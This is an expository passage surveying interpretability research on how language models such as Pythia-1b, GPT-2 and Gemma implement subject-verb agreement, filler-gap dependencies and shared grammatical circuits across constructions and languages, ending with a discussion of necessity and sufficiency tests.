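Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for agreement neurons in five sizes of GPT-2 and in two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They patched one neuron at a time, replacing its activation with the one it had when the model read the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural.

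In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the layers where neurons had the most effect depended on whether anything stood between the subject and the verb. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects of the strongest neurons grew steadily towards the last layers. When even a single adverb separated the two, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers, with a smaller role for the first layer, and fell to zero in the last layers. XLNet, which processes words in many different orders during training, showed the same pattern for all sentences.

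Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement. Their evidence, different profiles across layers, is only indirect, but the architecture also gives a reason to expect two mechanisms. If the verb directly follows the subject, the model predicts it at the subject's own position, so no information has to move between positions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate circuits in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. A "0-hop" circuit handles adjacent subjects and verbs without attention. Longer distances involve a "1-hop" circuit, which goes straight from the subject to the last word, and a "2-hop" circuit.

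Finlayson and colleagues got no consistent results for attention heads, and they cite earlier research that found no simple link between attention weights and syntactic behaviour. However, a head's attention weights need not change when "key" becomes "keys", because the head can attend to the same position and copy different information from it.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) got a much clearer result in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* by patching the whole output of each head in Gemma 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used sentences with a relative clause after the subject. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to that head's outputs at the last position. The first direction cleanly separated sentences with singular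 subjects from those with plural subjects.

A few later neurons respond to this direction. The most important, neuron 2069 in the same layer, has a positive activation when the subject is plural and then raises "are" and "were". When the subject is singular its activation is negative, and it raises "is", "has" and "was" instead. To test whether the direction itself controls the verb, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a multiple of it to the head's output, or subtracted one:

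new output = output ± α · p

Here p is the direction found with English sentences, and α sets the size of the change. In Spanish sentences, adding α · p switched the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other likely words stayed mostly the same. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with a similar role. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction completely reversed the choice of verb only in Spanish sentences with plural subjects.

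The head in Gemma 2B attends broadly to the context, not just to the subject. Patching shows that by the middle layers, words after the subject carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Other components have therefore probably moved this information to those words before the head uses it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà focused on the head and the neurons after it, and studied only Gemma models.

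### The circuit in Pythia-1b

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, traces how information about whether the subject is singular or plural moves from the subject onwards in Pythia-1b. The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, with eight attention heads in each. The paper identifies the circuit using sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", and compares the singular verbs "is", "was" and "has" with the plural verbs "are", "were" and "have".

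The circuit starts with ten neurons at the subject, which respond to plural nouns and little else. Neuron 5060 in layer 9, for instance, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words. So at this stage the circuit marks a singular subject only by the lack of a plural signal. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-70m, where most features for the subject's number are high for plurals and low for singulars. Yao and colleagues call the ten neurons amplifiers because they strengthen and pass on a signal that seems to exist already.

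Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) then carries the signal to the last position. It takes most of the signal from the subject and some from the preposition "near". Patching only what the head takes from the subject had about twice the effect of patching only what it takes from the preposition (0.38 against 0.18). Gemma 2B's main agreement head is also labeled L13H7, but this is a coincidence, since the two models have different architectures and were trained separately.

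Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 act on the signal at the last position. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it makes plural verb forms more likely and singular ones less likely. Neuron 4146 in the same layer does the opposite, and a third neuron also supports singular forms. The other five weaken agreement, and ablating them all strengthens the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25 per cent. It is unclear why the model has them, but Gemma 2B also has a head that makes the correct verb less likely.

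On the test pairs, the intact model has an average agreement gap of 3.48, so the right verb is typically e^3.48, or about 32, times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating the head and all 18 neurons lowers the gap to 0.76, which makes the right verb only about twice as probable:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%

Patching the same parts moves the gap to −2.29, so the model now considers the other verb about ten times as probable. Changing the subject itself would move it to −3.48:

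sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

The 18 neurons are a tiny share of the 114,688 that could take part in this route, which are those in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and layers 14 and 15 at the last position. Intervening on all of them, together with the head, gives a necessity of 83 per cent and a sufficiency of 88 per cent, each only five points higher than with the 18. Yao and colleagues also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other neurons' activations with those from randomly chosen sentences. The gap stayed between 3.5 and 3.7, whether the subjects of those sentences had the same grammatical number or the opposite one.

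These scores are better evidence for the head than for any particular neuron. On its own, the head is 67 per cent necessary and 68 per cent sufficient, and adding the neurons raises these figures by only 11 and 15 points. The neurons may still be essential, because patching the head already includes whatever the neurons before it contributed. The subject neurons can also control the verb without direct intervention on the head, but it takes about 31 of them, added in order of attribution score, to reach 50 per cent on both measures.

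Within the head, the signal is very narrow. The head's output before its final projection is a vector of 256 numbers, and distributed alignment search found one direction in it that carries practically the whole effect:

| Part of L13 H7 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 67% | 68% |
| One direction | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

The search trains the direction to score highly, so the scores for the other 255 dimensions of the head's output are more informative. Replacing those 255 dimensions slightly strengthens agreement, so the head seems to pass on the subject's number only through this direction.

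Yao and colleagues do not present this circuit as the model's whole mechanism for agreement. A second head, L15 H2, carries number and scores 14 per cent when tested alone, and some neurons at the preposition also take part. Ablating every neuron on the main route, along with L13 H7, still leaves a gap of 0.58 in favour of the right verb.

They also made several choices by hand. They started from 21 neurons, most with high attribution scores and a few picked because of an earlier analysis, and then dropped the three whose removal mattered least. Another team might have ended up with a somewhat different set, and this one may not be the smallest or the best.

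The circuit may also start too late in the model to show where the subject's number is first computed. Yao and colleagues left out the MLP in layer 0 because ablating it at the subject did severe damage, raising the model's loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats (a unit of log probability). Ablating the MLP in layer 5 made almost no difference. They suggest that layer 0 constructs the number feature and that the circuit only transports it. That is plausible, but the damage is weak evidence for it, because replacing layer 0's output with an average could also obscure much else about the noun.

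### Where the circuit works and where it fails

A circuit found with prepositional phrases might handle only prepositional phrases. Yao and colleagues therefore tested it on relative clauses, on subjects with the verb right after them, and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
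| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit does about as well on the relative clauses and the natural sentences as on the sentences used to find it. It also works with 13 nouns and 36 pairs of verb forms that were not used in the search. The signal seems to have a similar form in different constructions, because activations from one can control the verb in another. Activations from prepositional phrases were 78 per cent sufficient in subject relative clauses and 72 per cent sufficient in object relative clauses.

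Sentences with nothing between the subject and the verb are a partial exception. The circuit still accounts for most of the agreement in them, but activations from these sentences were only 53 to 59 per cent sufficient in other constructions. This fits the evidence from other models that agreement works somewhat differently when the subject and verb are adjacent, but it does not show that Pythia-1b has an entirely separate mechanism for these sentences.

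Patching fails when an adverb is added, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency falls to 42 per cent, and the patched model still scores the original verb higher, with a gap of 0.56. Without patching, the model handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb. Other components must therefore produce much of the agreement. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the end are specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. The extra distance is probably not the cause, because adjectives, opening phrases and longer distractors all leave sufficiency between 81 and 88 per cent.

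A circuit that explains most of the model's verb preference after "doctors" explains less than half of it after "doctors often". This matters for the capacity reading of competence because English speakers have no separate agreement rule for sentences with "often", and nothing in the model's outputs suggests that it has one.

Other searches have not found anything so compact. Africa (2025, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*) added attention heads from GPT-2 Small one at a time, keeping those that improved accuracy. With singular names such as "Alice", 12 heads reached 65 per cent accuracy, close to the full model's 70. With plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached only 53 per cent, against 88 for the full model, and the most complex setting took 125 of the model's 144 heads. I would not read much into the contrast, because the search selected only heads,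 its settings mixed number with tense and negation, and Africa warns that adding heads one by one can miss those that work only in combination.

### How the circuit changes during training

The developers of Pythia saved copies of each model throughout training, so researchers can look for the circuit at different stages. Training takes 143,000 steps. Tigges and colleagues report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that each step uses 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 300 billion.

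Models learn agreement early and quickly. Yao and colleagues count a singular-plural pair as correct only if the model chooses the right verb for both subjects. At step 512, the models still favour singular verbs whatever the subject is, and none gets even 2 per cent of pairs right. By step 2,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens or 1.4 per cent of training, Pythia-1b gets 99 per cent right. Its final accuracy drops slightly to 94.8 per cent, and the remaining errors involve attractors.

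From the outside, little seems to happen after step 2,000. Inside the model, the circuit shrinks and the main route moves to another head. The second column below gives the number of subject neurons needed for 50 per cent necessity and sufficiency, and each head's score is the lower of its own necessity and sufficiency:

| Step | Subject neurons | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
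| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons falls to its lowest point at step 18,000 and then partly recovers, though the exact counts are estimates. Membership is more stable than size, since 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 are still in it at the end of training. However, many of the neurons affect the verb mainly through L15 H7 early in training and mainly through L13 H7 by the end.

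To see whether Pythia-1b is unusual, Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, each trained from a different random start. In eight of them, the number of subject neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. The other two had sudden setbacks during training, and their neuron counts jumped at the same moments. One of these two lost much of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, relearned it, and still needed 255 neurons when training stopped.

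The heads vary more. The three most important heads at step 2,000 were never the same three at the end of training, but the leading head changed in only six of the ten versions. The leading head's final score ranged from 32 to 88 per cent, so some versions have no single dominant head like Pythia-1b's. Yao and colleagues built a full circuit only for Pythia-1b, and its neat structure may not be typical even of the Pythia family.

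Nobody has explained why the circuit reorganises. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit forms by chance from whatever features help, then serves as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one. In Pythia-1b, the position of the heads may also matter. A head in layer 15, the last layer, has almost no later neurons to act on its signal, whereas L13 H7 has two layers after it. Position cannot be a general explanation, because the main route moved to a later layer in two of the Pythia-410m versions.

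Tigges and colleagues had already found, at the coarser level of heads and MLP blocks, that a circuit's components can change during training while its algorithm stays the same. The same is true of the agreement circuit. At both step 2,000 and step 143,000, neurons at the subject respond to its number, and a few late heads carry that information to the verb. But head L13 H7 contributed almost nothing at step 2,000, when the model was already 99 per cent accurate, so the model's ability to make verbs agree cannot have depended on that head from the start.

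## Do different constructions and languages use the same parts?

In Pythia-1b, head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the verb, whether a prepositional phrase or a relative clause stands between them. But subject-verb agreement is a small part of grammar. A model must also link "who" to a gap, use "ever" only in the right contexts and, if it is multilingual, follow comparable rules in dozens of languages. It might use the same few parts for all of this, or separate parts for each construction. Researchers have compared constructions and languages at several levels of detail and reached different answers.

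### A language network in models

Some regions of the human brain respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. Hanna and colleagues review evidence that these regions, called the "language network", respond to both syntax and word meaning, behave similarly across languages, and play little part in mathematics, music or reasoning about other people's thoughts. Some neuroscientists dispute how sharp these boundaries are.

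Mahowald and colleagues (2024) linked the network to a distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is what a speaker needs to get the form of language right, including the sounds and structure of words, syntax, and the meanings of individual words. Functional competence is what a speaker needs to achieve things with language, and it draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and working out what others think. A model makes a formal error if it writes "The keys on the cabinet is" and a functional error if it names Rome as the capital of France. Grammatical competence is part of formal competence. Hanna and colleagues describe both kinds as abilities, so the distinction fits the capacity reading of competence better than the knowledge reading.

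AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units in models by the same contrast and argued in *The LLM Language Network* (2025) that these units form a language network too. Their evidence was that zeroing the units impaired the models and that the units predicted recordings of brain activity better than random units did.

Hanna and colleagues reject this conclusion because the damage could come from removing outlier neurons, the few with unusually large activations. To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that grammar suffers while other abilities survive. They also point out that removing a few important units can ruin performance even if the search has missed most of the units that matter. Their objection mainly concerns the ablation result. It does less to explain why the selected units predict brain activity, but that finding alone would not show that the model's grammar depends on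 them.

### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits instead. They chose five formal and five functional tasks and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each in five models. The last column gives the circuit's average size as a share of all the model's edges:

| Task | Kind | Example and expected continuation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | Formal | Maria said that … she | 0.40% |
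| Subject-verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet … are | 0.71% |
| Invented nouns ("wug test") | Formal | One trult, then two … trults | 2.08% |
| Negative polarity | Formal | The customer has … never (not "ever") | 2.24% |
| Category names | Formal | Roses are a type of … flower | 4.75% |
| Capital of a country | Functional | France, whose capital, … Paris | 0.99% |
| Later year | Functional | From the year 1842 to the year 18 … 43 or higher | 1.05% |
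| Coloured objects | Functional | Naming the colour of one object among three | 3.00% |
| Indirect object | Functional | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave water to … Bob | 3.24% |
| Entity tracking | Functional | Naming the object in one of several boxes | 4.54% |

They first measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

overlap = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

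They then measured cross-task faithfulness, which is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when it runs on another task. The medians were:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuits for formal tasks overlap only slightly more with each other than with circuits for other tasks, and the median overlap over all pairs of tasks is 0.11. If models had a language network like the brain's, the formal circuits would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest. The measured overlaps are less tiny than they look, since even the circuits for two almost identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, overlap by only 0.43. Nearly all the overlaps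 also exceed what two random circuits of the same sizes would produce.

Much of what the circuits share has little to do with grammar. Every circuit includes every MLP block, and 69 per cent of the edges common to all circuits connect MLP blocks, at all depths of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Excluding it at least halves the size of the circuits, but lowers the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. In Llama-3 8B, versions of the functional tasks with almost no language, such as "1842 < 18" for the later year, gave similar results, so the overlap between formal and functional circuits does not arise from the functional tasks' use of English sentences.

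Cross-task faithfulness separates formal from functional tasks more clearly. A circuit for one formal task typically preserves 11 per cent of the model's performance on another formal task, but only 1 to 5 per cent when the two tasks differ in kind. Even 11 per cent is poor, since each circuit preserves at least 85 per cent on its own task. The separation was stronger for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. At that level, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity did relatively well on each other's tasks and on the pronoun and invented-noun tasks. These circuits contain about a quarter of the model's components, and large circuits succeed at other tasks more easily. But circuits for functional tasks are about as large, so size cannot explain the separation.

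Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a broad pool of components that support formal tasks, and that different combinations of them may each be enough for the same task. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. It is evidence against a separate module for each construction, since a module should be necessary for its task, and against a single undivided language network.

### Units shared between types of agreement

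Kryvosheieva and colleagues used AlKhamissi and colleagues' method of selecting units to study syntax alone. They applied it to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using the 67 paradigms of BLiMP. A unit here is a single number in the residual stream at the output of one layer, so GPT2-XL, with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, has 76,800 units. For each paradigm, they selected the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished acceptable from unacceptable sentences.

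The selection is stable across sentences from the same paradigm. Separate searches on two halves of a paradigm's 1,000 sentence pairs found sets of units that shared 63 to 95 per cent of their members, depending on the paradigm, compared with 1 per cent for random sets. A control search used only acceptable sentences, half of them randomly labelled "unacceptable". If the method simply favoured outlier units, the same ones should have turned up in both halves of the data, but the overlap was 1.03 per cent, close to chance.

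This partly answers the outlier objection, because the units the method selects depend on the sentences. Some outliers could still respond to grammatical errors, however, and zeroing them could cause general damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly address this by replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros; ablating the selected units still did more harm than ablating random ones. In the main experiment, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on unseen pairs from the same paradigm by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for a random 1 per cent of units.

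The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but only 0.76 in DeepSeek-7B, where the effects were inconsistent. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. Paradigms with more stable sets of units did not show larger drops, so how reliably a unit responds to a kind of error is a poor guide to how much the model relies on that unit.

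Across all 2,211 pairs of paradigms, the overlap ranged from 0.05 to 86 per cent. The highest figure belongs to two paradigms that both test whether a determiner matches its noun in number ("this chair", "these chairs") and differ only in which of the two words changes. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared BLiMP's 12 broader categories, three types of agreement stood out:

| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other constructions |
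|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor ("girls", "themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

The overlaps within a type may partly reflect similar templates. Overlaps between types are harder to explain that way, because a determiner next to its noun looks quite different from a pronoun far from its antecedent. Most other categories are less cohesive. Filler-gap paradigms share 13.2 per cent of their units with each other and 5.2 per cent with the rest, while NPI paradigms share 6.8 and 3.5 per cent. Paradigms that test quantifiers share fewer units with each other than with other categories.

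One control makes the case for agreement less clear. Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs in acceptable sentences for others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent. They point out that this is a little below the overlap between types of agreement. But it is above the average overlap between agreement and other syntactic constructions, so some of the shared units may respond to word changes as well as to agreement.

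No unit in any model was among the top 1 per cent for all 67 paradigms, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units. This is a strict test, because a unit fails if it narrowly misses the cut-off on a single paradigm. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1 per cent for 52 paradigms. When the researchers ablated the units selected using one paradigm, they tested the model only on that same paradigm. They say further experiments must determine whether a model needs the units that two types of agreement share.

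### Filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items

Linguists have long treated questions, relative clauses and several other constructions as cases of one filler-gap relation. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether language models also process these constructions in a shared way. They applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to the residual stream, training each direction on all but one of the constructions and testing it on the one left out. If a direction learned from questions and relative clauses also controls the model's predictions in another construction, such as clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"), the constructions share a signal.

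Kumon and Yanaka object that different attention heads could write the same signal into the residual stream, so a shared direction need not come from shared parts. They therefore patched individual heads and MLP blocks in seven filler-gap constructions and eight kinds of context that allow NPIs. A typical filler-gap pair is "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The sentence can end after the first input, but in the second the verb still needs an object such as "her". Patching a head shows whether it helps carry the information that a filler still needs a gap.

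In Pythia-1b, three of the model's 128 heads (heads 5 and 6 in layer 7, and head 2 in layer 9) carried most of the information about the filler to the last word in all seven constructions. MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler before this step, and later MLP blocks turn the information into a prediction. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, whereas sentences about capital cities showed a different pattern. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion, also used a small shared set of heads. None of the three heads in Pythia-1b is the main agreement head, which is in layer 13, so the model seems to carry information about fillers and agreement by different routes.

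This shared mechanism developed earlier for some constructions than for others. Patching effects in the residual stream were close to their final strength by training step 4,000 for embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is …"). Embedded questions are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts in one collection of English text.

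NPIs, words like "any" and "ever", gave a different result. In Ladusaw's (1979) classic theory, they need a downward-entailing context, one in which a statement remains true when a narrower term replaces a broader one. "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples", but "A student ate fruit" does not imply "A student ate apples". Later theories distinguish several kinds of context, partly because NPIs also occur in questions. If a model checked for downward entailment, the same parts should matter in most NPI contexts. Earlier research by Jumelet and colleagues (2021) suggested that a small LSTM did check for it.

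Kumon and Yanaka found no such common mechanism. With "no" before the subject, information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts. In conditionals ("if") and superlatives ("the fastest kid that"), different attention and MLP blocks had the largest effects. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that NPIs depend on a mixture of syntax and meaning that varies by context. This is compatible with Hanna and colleagues' finding that the circuits for agreement and NPIs can do each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues used only one kind of NPI context, with "no" as the licensing word, so they could not compare contexts.

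Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the three filler-gap heads matter beyond the sentences used to find them. They multiplied the heads' activations by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and measured accuracy on BLiMP. Amplifying the heads improved accuracy on filler-gap paradigms or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. Accuracy also improved on sentence types not used in the search, such as those with a gap in subject position. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor for most paradigms with room to improve, with one exception.

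Accuracy also rose noticeably on islands, binding (which restricts what pronouns can refer to), quantifiers and even NPIs. On subject-verb agreement, the gains came only from sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. If so, the name "filler-gap heads" reflects how researchers found them more than what they do. Amplification also had a small effect outside tests of grammaticality. Amplifying filler-gap heads in a version of Gemma 3 1B raised accuracy from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent on HANS, which tests whether a model can avoid judging inferences by superficial word overlap. But Kumon and Yanaka do not report amplifying other heads by the same factor, so it is hard to tell how much of the wider improvement is due to these heads in particular.

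They also tested DAS on sentences with new templates and an entirely different vocabulary. The directions it had learned no longer worked reliably, while the pattern of patching effects stayed much the same. DAS also assigned too much importance to later layers in some cases. These problems weaken the evidence from Boguraev and colleagues, whose new test sentences changed whether nouns were animate but kept some of the same output words. The patching results still support their conclusion. However, the comparison favours patching, which has no learned directions that could fail on new sentences. With only 200 training examples per construction, DAS may also have missed a shared direction.

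### The same parts across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues extended their comparison to other languages using Gemma-3-4B, the model with the largest ablation effects. Agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10 per cent on average, while those for Chinese and English overlapped by 2.2 per cent. Most of the Chinese overlap came from classifiers, words used with nouns that must suit the noun's shape or animacy. Classifier units overlapped with English agreement units by 4 per cent. For the number and gender of Chinese pronouns, the overlap was about 1 per cent, the level expected by chance.

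Agreement was also less distinctive in Russian than in English. Paradigms for subject-predicate agreement shared 21 per cent of their units with each other and 16 per cent with constructions that do not involve agreement. Paradigms for word inflection, which BLiMP's Russian counterpart does not count as agreement, shared 44 per cent with each other. A language with many endings may lead a model to group its units by inflection more than by agreement.

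Kryvosheieva and colleagues made a wider comparison, using subject-verb agreement sentences in 90 languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72 per cent of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete data on their syntax, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units. The rank correlation across 1,586 pairs was a moderate 0.46, with a great deal of scatter. Languages with similar syntax often also have related vocabularies or the same script, and the correlation cannot separate these influences.

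*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) looked at attention heads instead, in 29 languages and six models from five families. Verbs change with the person or number of the subject in 24 of the languages, but not in four others, including Chinese and Swedish. English verbs change only in the third person singular. The researchers gave the models prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:", followed by a pronoun and all but the last token of the verb. A Spanish prompt might end in "yo habl" or "ella habl", leaving the model to supply "o" or "a".

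For each language, they patched every head in turn and measured how far this restored the preference for the right ending, which is the sufficiency score for a single head. They then correlated these per-head scores between languages within the same model. Among languages that conjugate, the correlations were clearly positive in every model family, including between languages that are not closely related.

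Languages without conjugation have no second verb ending to compare, so Gidi and colleagues also measured how much patching a head raised the score of the right word alone. By this measure, pairs of conjugating languages were much more similar than pairs in which only one language conjugates. English was more similar to the conjugating languages when the verb needed its third-person "-s". They conclude that sharing depends more on whether languages require the same grammatical operation than on which languages they are.

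The English result supports this well, because it compares a language with itself. The contrast with Swedish or Chinese is harder to interpret. If the verb has the same form after every pronoun, patching can only restore small differences in the model's confidence, and the lists of scores may be mostly noise. A low correlation would then mean there was no agreement mechanism to find, not that the model handles agreement differently.

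Gidi and colleagues also checked whether shared heads have the same function in different languages. They measured how each head divided its attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages. But high similarity is easy to achieve with only three categories. On average, heads give the pronoun 29 per cent of their attention in conjugating languages and 18 per cent in non-conjugating ones. The researchers call this difference stark, yet the cosine similarity between the two average profiles is 0.98. The correlations of patching scores can also overstate sharing, because they ignore the direction of an effect. A head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another can still count as shared.

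Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied only two languages in Gemma 2B, but they tested the signal itself by using a direction found with English sentences to switch the grammatical number of Spanish verbs. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than finding that the same heads are important in both languages.

### Why the answers differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things:

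| Study | Parts compared | Measure of sharing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges | Edges in both circuits | Little sharing, even among formal tasks |
| Hanna and colleagues | Whole circuits | Success on another task | More sharing within formal tasks than across the divide |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Units in the residual stream | Units in both top 1% sets | Sharing mainly among types of agreement |
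| Boguraev and colleagues | Directions in the residual stream | Success on a construction left out of training | Sharing among filler-gap constructions |
| Kumon and Yanaka | Heads and MLP blocks | Similar patterns of patching effects | Sharing for filler-gap constructions but not NPIs |
| Gidi and colleagues | Heads | Correlated patching effects | Sharing among languages that conjugate |

Counting shared parts gives each of them the same weight. Suppose two circuits have ten edges each and share two. Their overlap is 2/18, or 0.11, which is also the median that Hanna and colleagues found. Either circuit may do the other's task fairly well if the shared edges account for most of the effect, but it will fail if they contribute little. Hanna and colleagues defend cross-task faithfulness because it reflects how much each shared part matters.

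Whether two constructions seem to share parts also depends on the size of the parts being compared. A direction can spread over thousands of units without any of them reaching the top 1 per cent, so two constructions could share a direction and still have few selected units in common. A head can carry many signals, so two constructions can depend on the same head while using it for different things. For example, the main agreement head in Pythia-1b uses one direction out of 256 for the subject's number, which leaves plenty of room for other information.

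The studies also take their measurements at different points in the sentence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of a complete sentence. In "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", this comes after the error, so the units they selected may be responding to the error. In patching experiments, the input stops before the critical word, and researchers look for the parts that help predict it. A model could respond in the same way to every type of agreement error and still use separate parts to choose a verb, a determiner and a pronoun. It could also use the same parts to choose words in several constructions, even if it responds differently to errors in each.

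## What tests must a part pass to count as a grammatical mechanism?

Head 7 in layer 13 of Pythia-1b (L13 H7) scores 67 per cent for necessity and 68 per cent for sufficiency in subject-verb agreement. These scores are high for a single head, but they are not enough to determine whether it is a grammatical mechanism, because a component can pass one test and fail another, and any test can give misleading results.

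### Necessity, sufficiency and the case of two redundant heads

High necessity shows that the intact model relies on a component for the sentences tested, but not that the component's contribution is grammatical, because ablating some components damages nearly everything the model does. High sufficiency shows that copying the component's activation to another input also transfers the difference between singular and plural. But a head that only passes this signal along can score as high as one that computes it.

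Low necessity is also hard to interpret. Suppose two heads, A and B, each output +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. A later neuron adds the two outputs but cannot go above +1 or below −1, and the logit difference between "are" and "is" is twice the neuron's value:

z = 2 · max(−1, min(1, A + B))

If half the subjects are plural, each head's average output is 0, so mean ablation sets it to 0. With a plural subject, the results are:

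| Intervention | A | B | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 2 | |
| Ablate A | 0 | +1 | 2 | Necessity 0% |
| Ablate B | +1 | 0 | 2 | Necessity 0% |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Necessity 100% |
| Patch A from a singular input | −1 | +1 | 0 | Sufficiency 50% |
| Patch both | −1 | −1 | −2 | Sufficiency 100% |

If two heads are wholly responsible for a behavior but either is enough alone, a search that ablates one head at a time would discard both. Patching does better here because it makes one head send an opposing signal, which cancels the signal from the other.

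Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. By this standard, the shattering depends on neither rock, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller recommends that researchers switch components on as well as off. In the toy model, if both heads start at 0, setting A alone to +1 raises z from 0 to 2.

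Mueller also says that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect. The toy case is therefore extreme, but a milder version, in which each head's measured necessity is too low, can occur if a later component partly saturates.

Testing each link in a chain of causes is not enough to show that the first link affects the last. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and he survives because he ducks, but he does not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a neuron may affect an attention head, and the head may affect the verb, without the neuron affecting the verb. So a researcher also has to change the start of the route from subject to verb and measure the effect at the end.

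### Completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues developed tests for whole circuits while studying a different task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The task is to finish an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In GPT-2 small, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads that kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference between the two names when they ablated all the other heads.

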